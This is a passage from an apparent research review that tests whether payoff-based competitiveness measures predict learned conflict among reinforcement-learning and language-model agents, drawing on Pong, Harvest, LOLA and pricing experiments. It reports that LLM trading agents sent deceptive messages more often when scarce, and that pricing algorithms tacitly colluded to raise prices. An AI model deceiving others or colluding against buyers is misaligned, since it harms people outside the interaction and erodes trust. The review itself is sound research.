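The XLand evaluation by Stooke and colleagues is the closest to a test of whether competitiveness predicts conflict. Its test set combined 1,678 pairings of a world and a game with seven different co-players, for 11,746 tasks, far more than the nine environments behind the SocialJax correlation. But the researchers compared competitiveness only with the agent's score. If they had also counted how often players used their gadgets to remove one another in each game, they would have had much of such a test. It would still have covered only one line of agents, in which each generation learned partly from the one before.

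Studies of convergence, such as the one by Bichler and colleagues, have the right structure for this test, but they measure whether learning converges, not how agents treat each other. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) ran six learning rules on 1,000 random payoff tables and recorded how often each failed to converge. Pairwise correlations between the rules' failures ranged from 0.35 to 0.85, so a game that is difficult for one learner may be easy for another. A test of conflict should therefore include more than one learning algorithm.

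Other work covers many games but compares the learners rather than the games. *Cooperating with Machines* (2017) tested algorithms across a "periodic table" of two-player games, which sorts games by how each player ranks the four outcomes, to find algorithms that do well in all of them. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) is a platform that varies rewards from cooperative to competitive, partly to show how the ranking of algorithms changes along that range. Researchers could use either setup to test a measure by comparing how the learners behave in different games. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) could help them choose the games, because it links classes of payoff orderings to learning dynamics.

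Research on people has gone further. *Predicting Human Cooperation* (2016) compiled data from thirty versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and described each with nine variables, including (R − S)/(T − S), which equals the self-interest level whenever the temptation to exploit a cooperator is the main obstacle to cooperation. The same variable could be calculated for thirty training environments, but the human results can't replace that test, since people have motives that the game's payoffs don't include.

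## What happens when one environment is made more competitive

Several experiments have changed one setting in a single environment and recorded how the agents' behavior changed. They test the modest prediction that raising a measure of competitiveness within one environment raises learned conflict. The best known date from 2015 to 2020 and used simple games. Work from 2025 and 2026 repeats parts of them and adds experiments with language models.

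### Pong from contest to cooperation

Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017), in *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*, trained two independent learners to play Pong, a video game in which each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. A player who gets the ball past the opponent receives ρ, and the opponent receives −1. At ρ = 1 this is the ordinary zero-sum game. At ρ = −1 both players lose 1 whenever either misses the ball, so they share an interest in keeping it in play. The researchers trained the agents for 12.5 million steps at each of nine values of ρ and changed nothing else in the game.

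They counted hits per point, which shows how long the rallies were, and wall bounces per hit, which shows how often players used angled shots. They read angled shots as a sign of aggressive play. They also counted the frames that passed before the player who had just scored served again. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) printed these averages in a preprint with the same title:

| ρ | Hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before serving |
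|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 7.6 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.2 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.5 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.7 | 0.01 | 393 |

The agents' serving changed first. They took longer to serve as ρ fell, and at 0 and below, where no point can bring either player a positive reward, they stopped choosing to serve. The ball then came back into play only through their occasional random moves, after about 400 frames.

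Equal players each receive an average reward of (ρ − 1)/2 per point, which is negative for every ρ below 1. The agents still served at ρ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Tampuu and colleagues suggest that serving can be worthwhile when the opponent is out of position. The agents may also have overestimated their rewards, because in the zero-sum game both predicted rewards of around 0.5 in most situations, when equal players should expect about zero.

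According to the 2017 article, angled shots stayed frequent when ρ was 0 or higher and declined as ρ fell below 0. The preprint's averages are uneven above 0 but fall steadily below it. When one player is bound to miss soon, scoring earns a player ρ, while conceding earns −1. The difference between these rewards, ρ + 1, approaches 0 as ρ approaches −1, so players have less reason to attack.

Long rallies appeared suddenly, between −0.5 and −0.75. Both agents moved their paddles to the top edge of the screen, where a random move could take them off course in only one direction, and passed the ball straight across. They did not manage this every time, so the spread across games at −0.75 (±535 hits) was larger than the average. The article's text must be missing a minus sign where it places the jump at 0.75. The preprint gives 7.6 hits at 0.75 and 409.5 at −0.75, and a figure caption in the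 article mentions games at −0.75 in which the agents never reached the cooperative strategy.

These averages cover ten test games at each value of ρ, not ten training runs, so they don't show whether another pair of agents would change its behavior at the same points. Changing ρ also changed the size of the rewards, whose absolute values add up to 2 at either end of the range but only 1 at ρ = 0. The 2017 experiment rescaled the rewards to remove this difference. The preprint mentions no such step, so weaker learning may explain part of the dip in rally length around ρ = 0.

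### Why a single point is the wrong unit

The competitiveness index, calculated from the rewards for one point, would not have predicted any of these changes. The two players' rewards add up to ρ − 1 whoever scores, so one player gains by scoring exactly what the other loses. This makes the index 1 for every ρ above −1 (own calculation). At −1 the rewards don't vary and the index is undefined. By this measure, the game in which agents kept up rallies of several hundred hits was as competitive as ordinary Pong.

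The calculation leaves out the agents' influence on how many points they play. When ρ is below 1, each point lowers the pair's combined reward by 1 − ρ, so both agents gain from playing fewer points. This shared interest appears only in returns over a longer stretch of play.

Suppose an episode lasts a fixed time, and each player either attacks or just keeps the ball up. If both attack, they play 20 points and win 10 each. If only one attacks, they play 10 points and the attacker wins 8. If neither attacks, nobody misses. Attacking then changes a player's own return by 8ρ − 2, whatever the other player does, and the index for the whole episode is

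CCI = 9(1 + ρ)² / [9(1 + ρ)² + 25(1 − ρ)²].

| ρ | Index for one point | Index for the episode | Own gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.76 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.26 | −2 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.04 | −6 |
| −1 | undefined | 0 | −10 |

The values depend on the invented numbers of points (own calculations), but any example in which conduct affects the number of points would show the same problem. In this example, attacking stops being advantageous at 0.25. Real agents also need the skill to keep a rally going, and Tampuu and colleagues point out that agents without it may do better by competing for the smaller penalty.

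The episode should last a fixed amount of time. A game of Pong ends when one player reaches 21 points, so undiscounted totals for whole games would not include any benefit from delaying a serve, even though agents that discount later rewards do gain from postponing a loss.

### Scarce apples and long time-outs

In Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. Leibo and colleagues varied how long an apple took to grow back and how long a player stayed out of the game after two hits, but kept the reward at 1 per apple. After 40 million training steps, they counted how many times each agent fired and divided that by the time both players were in the game.

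The agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or time-outs were long, and less so when apples were plentiful or time-outs short. The caption to the results describes aggression as the result of both conditions together, so it isn't clear how much either does alone. The differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further learning changed an agent's firing rate, the rate almost always rose. Leibo and colleagues plot the rates but don't list them, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with results from other games.

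A simple model helps to explain the effect of scarcity. Suppose one player can collect at most 10 apples per 100 steps, and two players share equally whatever grows (own calculations):

| Apples grown per 100 steps | Each of two players collects | One player alone collects | Gain from the rival's absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 16 | 8 | 10 | 2 (25%) |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 (100%) |
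| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 (100%) |

Removing the rival gains a player nothing unless the two players together can eat apples faster than they grow. Leibo and colleagues similarly remark that when apples were very plentiful, even the most patient agents did not learn to attack, because no agent could collect the apples fast enough. Once apples are scarce enough, removing the rival doubles a player's income, and making apples even scarcer does not increase the percentage gain. Doubling the time-out doubles the gain from a successful attack without changing the time it takes to aim.

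The competitiveness index would measure only part of this. When apples are plentiful, the players' harvests hardly affect each other, which gives an index of about 0.5 for two players. When every apple gets eaten, any apple that one player takes is lost to the other, and the index approaches 1. A longer time-out then changes who gets the apples but not how many there are, so the index would stay near 1 while the incentive to attack kept rising (own reasoning).

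### Why Wolfpack responds differently

In Wolfpack, Leibo and colleagues varied how much more reward a joint capture gave than a lone one, and how close the second wolf had to be to share in it. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus was larger and when the radius was wider. Some pairs found each other first and then chased the prey, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

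The bonus result is easier to interpret than the radius result. Leibo and colleagues measured cooperation by the average number of wolves per capture. If that number includes every wolf inside the radius, as the reward does, a wider radius raises it even when the wolves move as before.

The two games differ most clearly in the effect of network size. Agents with larger neural networks attacked more in Gathering but hunted alone less in Wolfpack. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder than collecting apples, which an agent can do with little regard for the other player. In Wolfpack, coordinating with a partner is harder than hunting alone. The extra capacity helped agents learn the harder policy in both games. An analyst who tests a planned environment with agents that have small networks could therefore underestimate conflict in a game like Gathering and overestimate it in a game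 like Wolfpack.

Two other changes to the agents each affected defection the same way in both games. Agents that valued later rewards more defected more. In Gathering, this is probably because an attacker benefits only later, when it can collect apples undisturbed. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience defected less. In Gathering, the extra experience helped them more with dodging the beam than with aiming it.

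### Fighting that protects the harvest

In the harvesting game studied by Perolat and colleagues, the agents themselves made apples scarce. Each of the twelve agents had a beam that could remove a rival, but early in training they found no benefit in it and quickly learned not to use it. Once they had learned to strip the map, they discovered that removing a rival could get them more of the remaining apples. They first attacked when apples were very scarce and then, as training went on, when apples were more and more plentiful. The rules were the same throughout, so a single number for the environment could not have described both the peaceful phase and the violent one.

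The fighting also raised the total harvest, which eventually recovered to slightly above its level at the start of training. Agents that were out of the game ate nothing, so the apples had time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the aggression stopped but the failure to cooperate got worse, and the agents frequently ran out of apples before the end of the episode. A measure that rises with one kind of learned conflict may therefore fall with another.

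Another experiment compared three maps with the same number and arrangement of apples but different walls. One had a single entrance to each region, one had two extra entrances, and one had no inner walls. Inequality was greater where agents could more easily keep others out. The first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the reward for a long time. On a fourth map, where one region had denser and faster-growing apples, the other agents never caught up. An apple was worth a reward of 1 on every map, so a measure based only on the players' goals, such as XLand's count over game states, would give all four maps the same value.

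Recent work has reproduced the collapse of the harvest. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) trained agents on Harvest with two existing methods. With both, the group's reward rose steeply, peaked, and then settled at a much lower level, with hardly any apples left on the map. Agents with an added preference for altruism and fairness learned more slowly, but their group reward ended at about the other methods' peak. There is less new evidence for the violent recovery. *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes sustainability in Harvest to agents excluding rivals rather than showing restraint, but it takes the three-stage pattern from earlier work.

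More competition can also make agents avoid each other. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, agents that could attack each other spent a smaller fraction of their time within sight of one another than agents in the default version did. An experimenter who counted only attacks would miss this response.

### Scarcity among language models

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied populations of language-model agents that each decide at each step whether to try to use a shared resource, without knowing its capacity or how many other agents there are. When the resource was scarce, mixing different language models and letting the agents learn by reinforcement each made overload more common, while forming groups made it less common. Overload is a failure to coordinate and need not involve hostility.

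In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents earn energy by taking jobs and spend it on deciding what to do. The researchers cut the number of available jobs from 12 to 6 per round and expected every agent to struggle. The larger models stayed active for fewer rounds, but the three small models lasted the whole game. In the cooperative setting, two of the small models earned more energy per unit spent than they had with 12 jobs. A shorter list may have made the good jobs easier to find. If so, the cut made the task easier as well as more competitive, and either effect could explain a change in the agents' behavior.

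*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found that the odds of a trading agent sending a deceptive or otherwise misaligned message were 1.58 times as high when its inventory was in the lowest quarter for that run (95% interval 1.09 to 2.29). Comparing each agent only with itself gave a similar figure, 1.51. The estimate fell to 1.36 or 1.31 when other language models judged the messages, and to 1.10 with a panel of three. All three of those intervals included 1, which would mean no difference. The researchers observed low inventory but did not impose it. They also could not tell whether agents misstated facts to obtain goods or just checked less carefully when they were short.

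### Changing how much agents care about others

The experiments so far changed the rewards or the rules. Another way to vary competition is to change how each agent values the others' rewards. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, did this with social value orientation, a concept from psychology that describes how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. They express the division as an angle,

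θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward),

and give each agent a target angle θ*. The agent then maximises

own reward − w·|θ* − θ|,

where the weight w sets how much the target matters. A target of 0° is called individualistic, 45° prosocial and 90° altruistic. A range from 0° to 90° leaves out the competitive orientation, which *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) defines as maximising the difference between one's own outcomes and others'.

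Even so, an agent with a target of 0° does better when the others do worse, which isn't true of an agent trained only on its own reward. If it earns 1 and the others earn 1 on average, the angle is 45° and the agent is penalized, but there is no penalty if the others earn nothing. This may explain why, in SocialJax, agents with a 0° target had returns of 12 in Coins and 6 in Mushrooms, while agents with individual rewards had returns of 39 and 232. The added term may also make learning harder, and the results don't separate the two explanations. In the Harvest games, however, the 0° agents did slightly better than those with individual rewards.

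Guo and colleagues trained agents at five target angles in each SocialJax environment. The last column gives the step from one angle to the next with the largest rise in returns, and its share of the rise from 0° to 90° (own calculations). If returns rose steadily, each of the four steps would account for 25%.

| Environment | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° | Largest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
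| Coins | 12 | 60 | 160 | 162 | 162 | 22.5° to 45° (66%) |
| Mushrooms | 6 | 51 | 292 | 321 | 401 | 22.5° to 45° (61%) |
| Coop Mining | 210 | 208 | 416 | 630 | 648 | 45° to 67.5° (49%) |
| Clean Up | 0 | 0 | 51 | 1,060 | 1,411 | 45° to 67.5° (72%) |
| Harvest: Open | 80 | 69 | 68 | 238 | 255 | 45° to 67.5° (97%) |
| Harvest: Closed | 81 | 75 | 75 | 299 | 310 | 45° to 67.5° (98%) |
| Harvest: Partnership | 77 | 72 | 72 | 226 | 234 | 45° to 67.5° (98%) |
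| Gift Refinement | 104 | 105 | 105 | 107 | 228 | 67.5° to 90° (98%) |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 23 | 23 | 24 | 35 | 53 | 67.5° to 90° (60%) |

Guo and colleagues say in their summary that returns increase with the angle and are lowest at 0°. The overall trend is upward, but returns in all three Harvest games fell slightly between 0° and 45° before they jumped. Returns in Gift Refinement hardly changed until the last step, and those in Coins stopped improving after 45°. The table doesn't show how much returns varied between training runs, and the configuration printed for Clean Up uses a single random seed, so small differences between neighbouring angles may be due to chance.

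McKee and colleagues had found a similar contrast between two games in 2020. They drew groups of five players from populations of 30 agents with varied targets, and averaged the collective returns over 16 populations at each mean angle:

| Mean target angle | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | 553 | 659 | 764 | 861 | 1,168 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 2 | 6 | 319 | 1,939 |

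Clean Up again stayed near zero up to 45° and then rose sharply. HarvestPatch, which is related to the SocialJax Harvest games, rose gradually. Mixing agents with different targets may have made its rise more gradual, but the maps and group sizes also differed.

More concern for others did not always raise returns. In Clean Up, populations in which every agent had a 90° target returned 564, less than a third of the return of the varied populations averaging 75°. When all the agents preferred that the others get the reward, most worked for the group and a few collected the apples.

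The selfish populations in the same study also show that learned conflict depends heavily on what the weapon does. Firing the beam reduced the shooter's reward by 1 and the target's by 50, but did not remove anyone from the game. Selfish agents fired often at first and soon learned to stop, but they still failed to preserve the apples or clean the river. In Perolat and colleagues' game, where the beam carried no direct penalty and took rivals away from the apples, agents learned to use it more and more.

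### Gradual and abrupt responses

When an environment's incentives change smoothly, behavior can stay the same over a wide range and then change abruptly. In the running example of a prisoner's dilemma with reward exchange, the competitiveness index drops from 0.85 to 0.67 as the share of its own reward that each player keeps falls from 1 to 0.8, but a selfish player in a single round still defects whatever its partner does. At a share of 0.6 the index is 0.18, and just below that share the player always cooperates (own calculations). The index values alone don't show that the best choice changes at 0.67 and 0.18.

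Some environments also have their own thresholds. In SocialJax's Clean Up, for example, no apples grow until at least three agents are cleaning. Making agents slightly more concerned for others may therefore have no visible effect until enough of them change their behavior together.

The position of the jump also depends on how the experimenter builds the scale. In Clean Up, a target angle of 45° produced a return of 51, while reward exchange produced 1,260 when each agent gave the others' rewards a quarter of the weight of its own. Both settings lie between selfishness and full concern for the group, but the two scales aren't equivalent, so an analyst can't apply a threshold from one to the other.

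Averages can hide an abrupt change in behavior. At a mean angle of 60°, the average return in Clean Up was 319 with a standard deviation of 335, which suggests that some populations had learned to cooperate and others had not. If so, the average describes neither group. The Pong rallies at ρ = −0.75 varied just as widely from one test game to the next. High variation at one setting may mean that the setting is close to the point where behavior changes.

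*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied how strongly the payoffs favoured defection and how often the agents explored, meaning that they tried actions other than the one they currently rated best. All the agents shared one network, and the researchers averaged 30 training runs for each combination of settings. Cooperation fell continuously as either setting rose. With little exploration, it stayed high even where the payoffs favoured defection, but beyond a critical amount of exploration, it fell quickly as the payoffs favoured defection more strongly. The same increase in competitiveness could therefore have almost no effect or a large one, depending on how much the learning algorithm made the agents explore.

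The size of a change in a smooth index is therefore a poor guide to the size of its effect. In Harvest: Open, comparing 0° with 90° would strongly support the modest prediction, while comparing 0° with 45° would show a small effect in the wrong direction. Testing only the two ends also can't show where between them behavior changes. It is better to start with widely spaced settings, add more around the largest change in behavior, and report how many training runs cooperated at each setting. Analysts can then compare the index with the share of runs that cooperated, which can vary smoothly even if each run either cooperates fully or not at all.

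*Coopetition-Gym v1* makes this kind of experiment easier. Each of its environments can give agents their private rewards, the group's average reward, or their own rewards plus a weighted share of the others', while the rules stay the same. An agent's action is a single number for how much it cooperates, so the experimenter can record a gradual change in behavior without first deciding which policies count as cooperation.

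## Why the same rewards can produce different conduct

A measure calculated only from payoffs has the same value whenever the payoffs are the same, so even if it describes agents' incentives well, it can't predict differences in what agents with identical rewards learn to do. Experiments have traced such differences to the learning algorithm, the partners an agent trains with, the order of training, the size of the group and chance events during exploration.

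### Learners that influence each other's learning

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. An agent's policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round.

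Some pairs were ordinary independent learners. Others used a new rule, LOLA, named after the paper's title. If V₁ and V₂ are the two agents' expected returns and θ₁ and θ₂ their policies, the rules work as follows:

1. An independent learner works out how a small change in θ₁ would affect V₁ if θ₂ stayed fixed, and moves θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁.
2. A LOLA learner first predicts its opponent's next learning step, Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂, on the assumption that the opponent is an independent learner with step size η.
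3. It then estimates its own return after that step as V₁ + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁.
4. It changes θ₁ to raise this estimate. Since θ₁ affects what the opponent gains from each choice, it also affects the direction of Δθ₂.

In this game, cooperating always lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. Suppose agent 1's probability of cooperating is higher by p after agent 2 cooperates than after it defects. Cooperating then lowers agent 2's reward by 1 now and raises its expected reward in the next round by 2p, or 1.92p with the discount factor of 0.96. Agent 2 therefore gains from cooperating if p is above 0.52 (own calculation). An independent learner ignores how p affects its partner's learning, but a LOLA learner takes this into account, so it has a reason to reciprocate.

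Over 50 training runs, pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98 per round, which is almost complete mutual defection. LOLA pairs averaged −1.06, close to full cooperation. The LOLA agents played tit-for-tat (cooperating first, then copying the partner's last move) 81% of the time, compared with 21% for independent learners. Both kinds of pair had the same single-round payoffs, with a competitiveness index of 0.90, a potentialness of 1 and a self-interest level of 0.67 (own calculations).

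LOLA can be set to predict several of the opponent's learning steps instead of one, and this setting can change the result. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) found that agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead but did badly when they looked many steps ahead. Agents that looked many steps ahead tried to extort each other, meaning that each tried to push the other into cooperating while keeping the larger share for itself. *COLA* (2022) identifies an inconsistency in the original rule, since a LOLA agent assumes its opponent is an independent learner even when the opponent also uses LOLA.

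LOLA also needs access to the opponent's policy. In the Coin Game, which has the same rewards as Coins in SocialJax, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. The figure fell to about 60% when the agents had to estimate the opponent's policy from its behaviour.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a second family of methods, in which an agent learns to influence others by observing how they change over many episodes. Meulemans and colleagues used this approach and found that groups reached cooperation when these learning-aware agents trained alongside independent learners, but ended in mutual defection when all the agents were learning-aware.

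Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got a similar result without any special learning rule. Their payoffs are those of Foerster and colleagues with 2 added to each, so all three measures have the same values as before. The agents could remember a whole 100-round episode. They played half their episodes against another learner and half against fixed strategies drawn at random, without being told which kind of opponent they faced. They learned to cooperate with each other. Agents that trained only against another learner defected, and so did agents that were told who their opponent was.

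Weis and colleagues explain the difference by testing each step separately:

- Training against many fixed strategies taught an agent to work out its opponent's strategy during an episode and adapt to it.
- A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to exploit this by extorting cooperation.
- When two such extortionists trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperating, and both gradually became more cooperative.

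An agent that already knows who it faces doesn't need to adapt during the episode, so the other learner has less influence over it. The last step was less reliable with advantage actor-critic, a standard algorithm. Some pairs trained with it cooperated at first but later returned to defection. But the full mixed training led to cooperation with this algorithm too.

### A dilemma that disappeared with better training

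In Externality Mushrooms, five agents choose among mushrooms of different colours. Eating a red mushroom gives the eater a reward of 1. Eating a green one gives a reward of 2, divided equally among all five agents, so the eater gets only 0.4. Eating a mushroom also makes more of the same colour grow. Choosing red looks selfish, while choosing green looks cooperative.

The agents that Willis and colleagues trained directly in the five-player game ate almost nothing but red mushrooms. Other agents began alone and gained other players one at a time. They learned to eat more of the shared mushrooms, which increased their own rewards.

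The gradual training probably helped because the eater's reward for a green mushroom falls as players are added, from 2 with one player to 1 with two and 0.67 with three. A lone agent can therefore discover at once that green is better. With five players, most of the benefit comes later, when other agents eat the green mushrooms that have grown and everyone gets another 0.4 for each. One and a half more green mushrooms are enough to make up for the lower immediate reward, ignoring any extra red ones (own calculation). An agent that starts with five players rarely connects those later rewards with its own earlier choice.

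Willis and colleagues then mixed the two kinds of agent and drew a Schelling diagram from 225 episodes per mix. Agents generally did better with the cooperative policy, and total reward was highest with one defector, so the game did not meet the definition of a social dilemma. The apparent conflict arose because some agents had not learned the behavior that would benefit them.

Reward sharing can't by itself show whether agents missed the delayed benefit or had a real conflict of interest. With a full team reward, each agent gets 0.4 for any green mushroom and 0.2 for any red one, so green becomes the better choice immediately. Sharing would therefore help in both cases, and either could explain some of the improvement it brought in the SocialJax version of the game. Willis and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by introducing sharing only after the gradual training, and it brought no improvement.

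### How a larger group spreads the cost of an apple

In Commons Harvest, groups of up to four agents preserved the apples while larger groups stripped the patches, even though the reward for an apple and the rules for regrowth stayed the same. Willis and colleagues' explanation is that the agent that picks an apple keeps all of it, but everyone shares the loss from slower regrowth.

Suppose that picking one more apple now costs the group 4.5 apples later, and that the n agents would have shared those apples equally. The picker's own return changes by 1 − 4.5/n (own calculations):

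| Agents | Change for the picker | Change for all the others together |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.25 | −2.25 |
| 4 | −0.13 | −3.38 |
| 5 | +0.10 | −3.60 |
| 7 | +0.36 | −3.86 |

The group loses 3.5 in every row, but the picker gains when there are five or more agents. The first agents to overharvest therefore increase their rewards, but once every agent overharvests, all of them are worse off than before.

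This model has a self-interest level of 4.5/n, or 0.64 for seven agents, about twice the measured level of 0.29 to 0.33. Matching the measurement would require only 2.0 to 2.3 lost apples, but then groups of three and four should have overharvested too (own calculation). The order of training may be one reason for the mismatch. The small groups inherited restraint from an agent that had learned alone, while the sharing experiment had to change seven agents that were already stripping the patches. The true loss from taking an apple also depends on the other agents, because leaving one achieves little if another agent is about to take it.

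Conflicting interests explain only part of the loss in large groups. Even with a full team reward, seven agents collected less in total than one agent working alone. Willis and colleagues point out that everyone would have gained if one agent had harvested with the solo policy and the other six had stood idle in a corner. Counting the whole shortfall as learned conflict would therefore mislabel a good deal of poor coordination.

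### Pricing algorithms that keep prices high

Cooperation between agents can also harm people outside the game. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let Q-learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. Without communicating or being instructed to collude, the algorithms learned to charge well above the competitive price, the equilibrium when sellers meet only once. The effect weakened with more sellers but was still substantial with three or four. A test that counts failure to cooperate among the sellers would score this as a success, although buyers pay more.

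Repeated play gives sellers a possible reason to keep prices high, because a seller that undercuts its rival earns more today but may lose from a price war later. When Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for one period, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. They interpreted this as punishment. They argued that high prices count as collusion only when punishment supports them, because earlier experiments had found high prices even among short-sighted algorithms with no memory, which cannot punish a rival.

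Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, dispute this interpretation. They trained 1,024 pairs in the same market, where each seller chooses from 15 prices and remembers only the last price of each. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the pairs averaged 0.67. The fall and recovery after a forced price cut also reappeared. But with learning switched off, further tests did not support the idea of punishment:

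- A forced price *increase* led the rival to cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, just as a forced cut usually did.
- In 914 pairs, play returned to the same price or cycle of prices from all 225 possible starting points, so recovery would have followed any disturbance.
- Cutting the price for one period was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but the best possible plan against the partner's fixed policy earned an average of 17.5% more than the agents did.
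- When agents from different training runs met, the average fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

The high prices were real, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the prices lasted because neither seller tried the deviations that would have been profitable. The gain from the best plan was still 10.4% in five pairs trained for as long as Calvano and colleagues required, though that is a small sample. The dispute concerns simple Q-learning. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms do sometimes learn high prices at which each seller is making its best reply to the other, and learn them much faster.

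Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that chance alone can determine which price sellers settle on. In their model, sellers experiment for a limited time and then always choose the price they rate best. If they happen to charge the same high price the whole time they experiment, they never learn that undercutting would earn them more, and they stay at that price. The same argument works for the competitive price, so identical sellers in identical markets can end up at either. Because the proof relies on a single sequence of choices for each outcome, it shows that each has a positive probability but not how often either would occur.

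The design of the algorithm also matters. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso divided the same price range into more steps without adding training time, the average on their scale fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200. In a comparison described in *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), sellers reached competitive prices if they could see what every price would have earned, but charged more if they saw only the result of the price they chose. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), enough random exploration can prevent high prices altogether, and there is little evidence that sellers use Q-learning much in practice.

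*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This doesn't show that the software had learned to punish, since *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that much simpler pricing systems can produce high prices without any threats.

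### A punishment action that agents fail to use

A designer can add punishment to the rules, but agents may not learn to use it well. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave agents an action that reduces both another agent's reward and the punisher's own. In the Coin Game, each reduction could be as large as 1.1, so a full punishment outweighed the 1 point gained by taking a partner's coin. Standard independent learners failed to punish effectively and kept taking each other's coins. LOLA agents took fewer coins but did not stop.

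Tang and colleagues' own method trains a network to recognise which of a partner's actions do the most harm. It fines those actions, but less often if earlier fines have not reduced them. Agents using the method reached a joint return of 24.6, compared with 0.01 when the researchers removed the network. The option to punish can therefore help a lot or hardly at all, depending on the learner. Because the method sets when agents punish, the result doesn't show that they would discover such a policy by themselves.

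### Can the game include these causes?

A defender of payoff measures can reply that these experiments measured the wrong game. If group size, memory or punishment affects conduct, an analyst should include it before calculating anything. This works for some causes but not for others:

| Cause | Can the analyst include it before training? | What the measure still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Yes, by running the full group | Policies missing from the table |
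| Discount factor and episode length | Yes, by using returns over the whole period | Which of several equilibria the agents reach |
| Punishment action | Yes, as part of the rules | Whether agents learn to use it |
| Memory and observations | Partly, by limiting the strategies in the table | How agents learn from what they observe |
| Training partners | Partly, if their strategies are fixed | Partners that are also learning |
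| Learning algorithm | Only as a choice between algorithms | Payoffs that nobody knows before training |
| Starting estimates, order of training and chance | No | Which outcome a particular run reaches |

This reply works most clearly for group size, because a table built from runs with all seven agents in Commons Harvest can include the incentive to overharvest.

Including the length of play is less successful. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma of Foerster and colleagues, suppose each player chooses between tit-for-tat and always defecting. With a discount factor of 0.96, the average payoffs per round are (own calculations):

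| | Tit-for-tat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | −1, −1 | −2.04, −1.92 |
| Always defect | −1.92, −2.04 | −2, −2 |

The competitiveness index falls from 0.90 for a single round to 0.01, which suggests almost no conflict. But the new payoff table is a stag hunt with two equilibria, and independent learners nearly always ended up at the bad one. The self-interest level stays at 0.67 because tit-for-tat is still the worse choice against a partner who always defects. It therefore reflects the risk of the bad outcome, which the index does not, but it can't be used to show that LOLA agents would reach the good equilibrium.

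The learning algorithm can itself become a strategy. Foerster and colleagues paired the two kinds of learner and recorded their average rewards:

| | Independent learner | LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learner | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| LOLA | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

LOLA is the better choice against either opponent, and the index for this table is only 0.07 (own calculation). The dilemma has disappeared, but the table describes developers' choice of algorithm. Filling in the table also required training every pair, so it could not have been used to predict how those pairs would behave.

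Conduct can also depend on starting conditions, some of which belong to the learners rather than the environment. In *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback*, Wang, Hua and Liu (2026) simulated agents whose behaviour changes a shared resource, which in turn changes their payoffs. When this feedback reinforced existing behaviour, the outcome could depend strongly on the initial level of the resource and on the agents' initial estimates of each action's value. A measure of the environment can include the initial resource level, but the initial estimates are properties of the learners.

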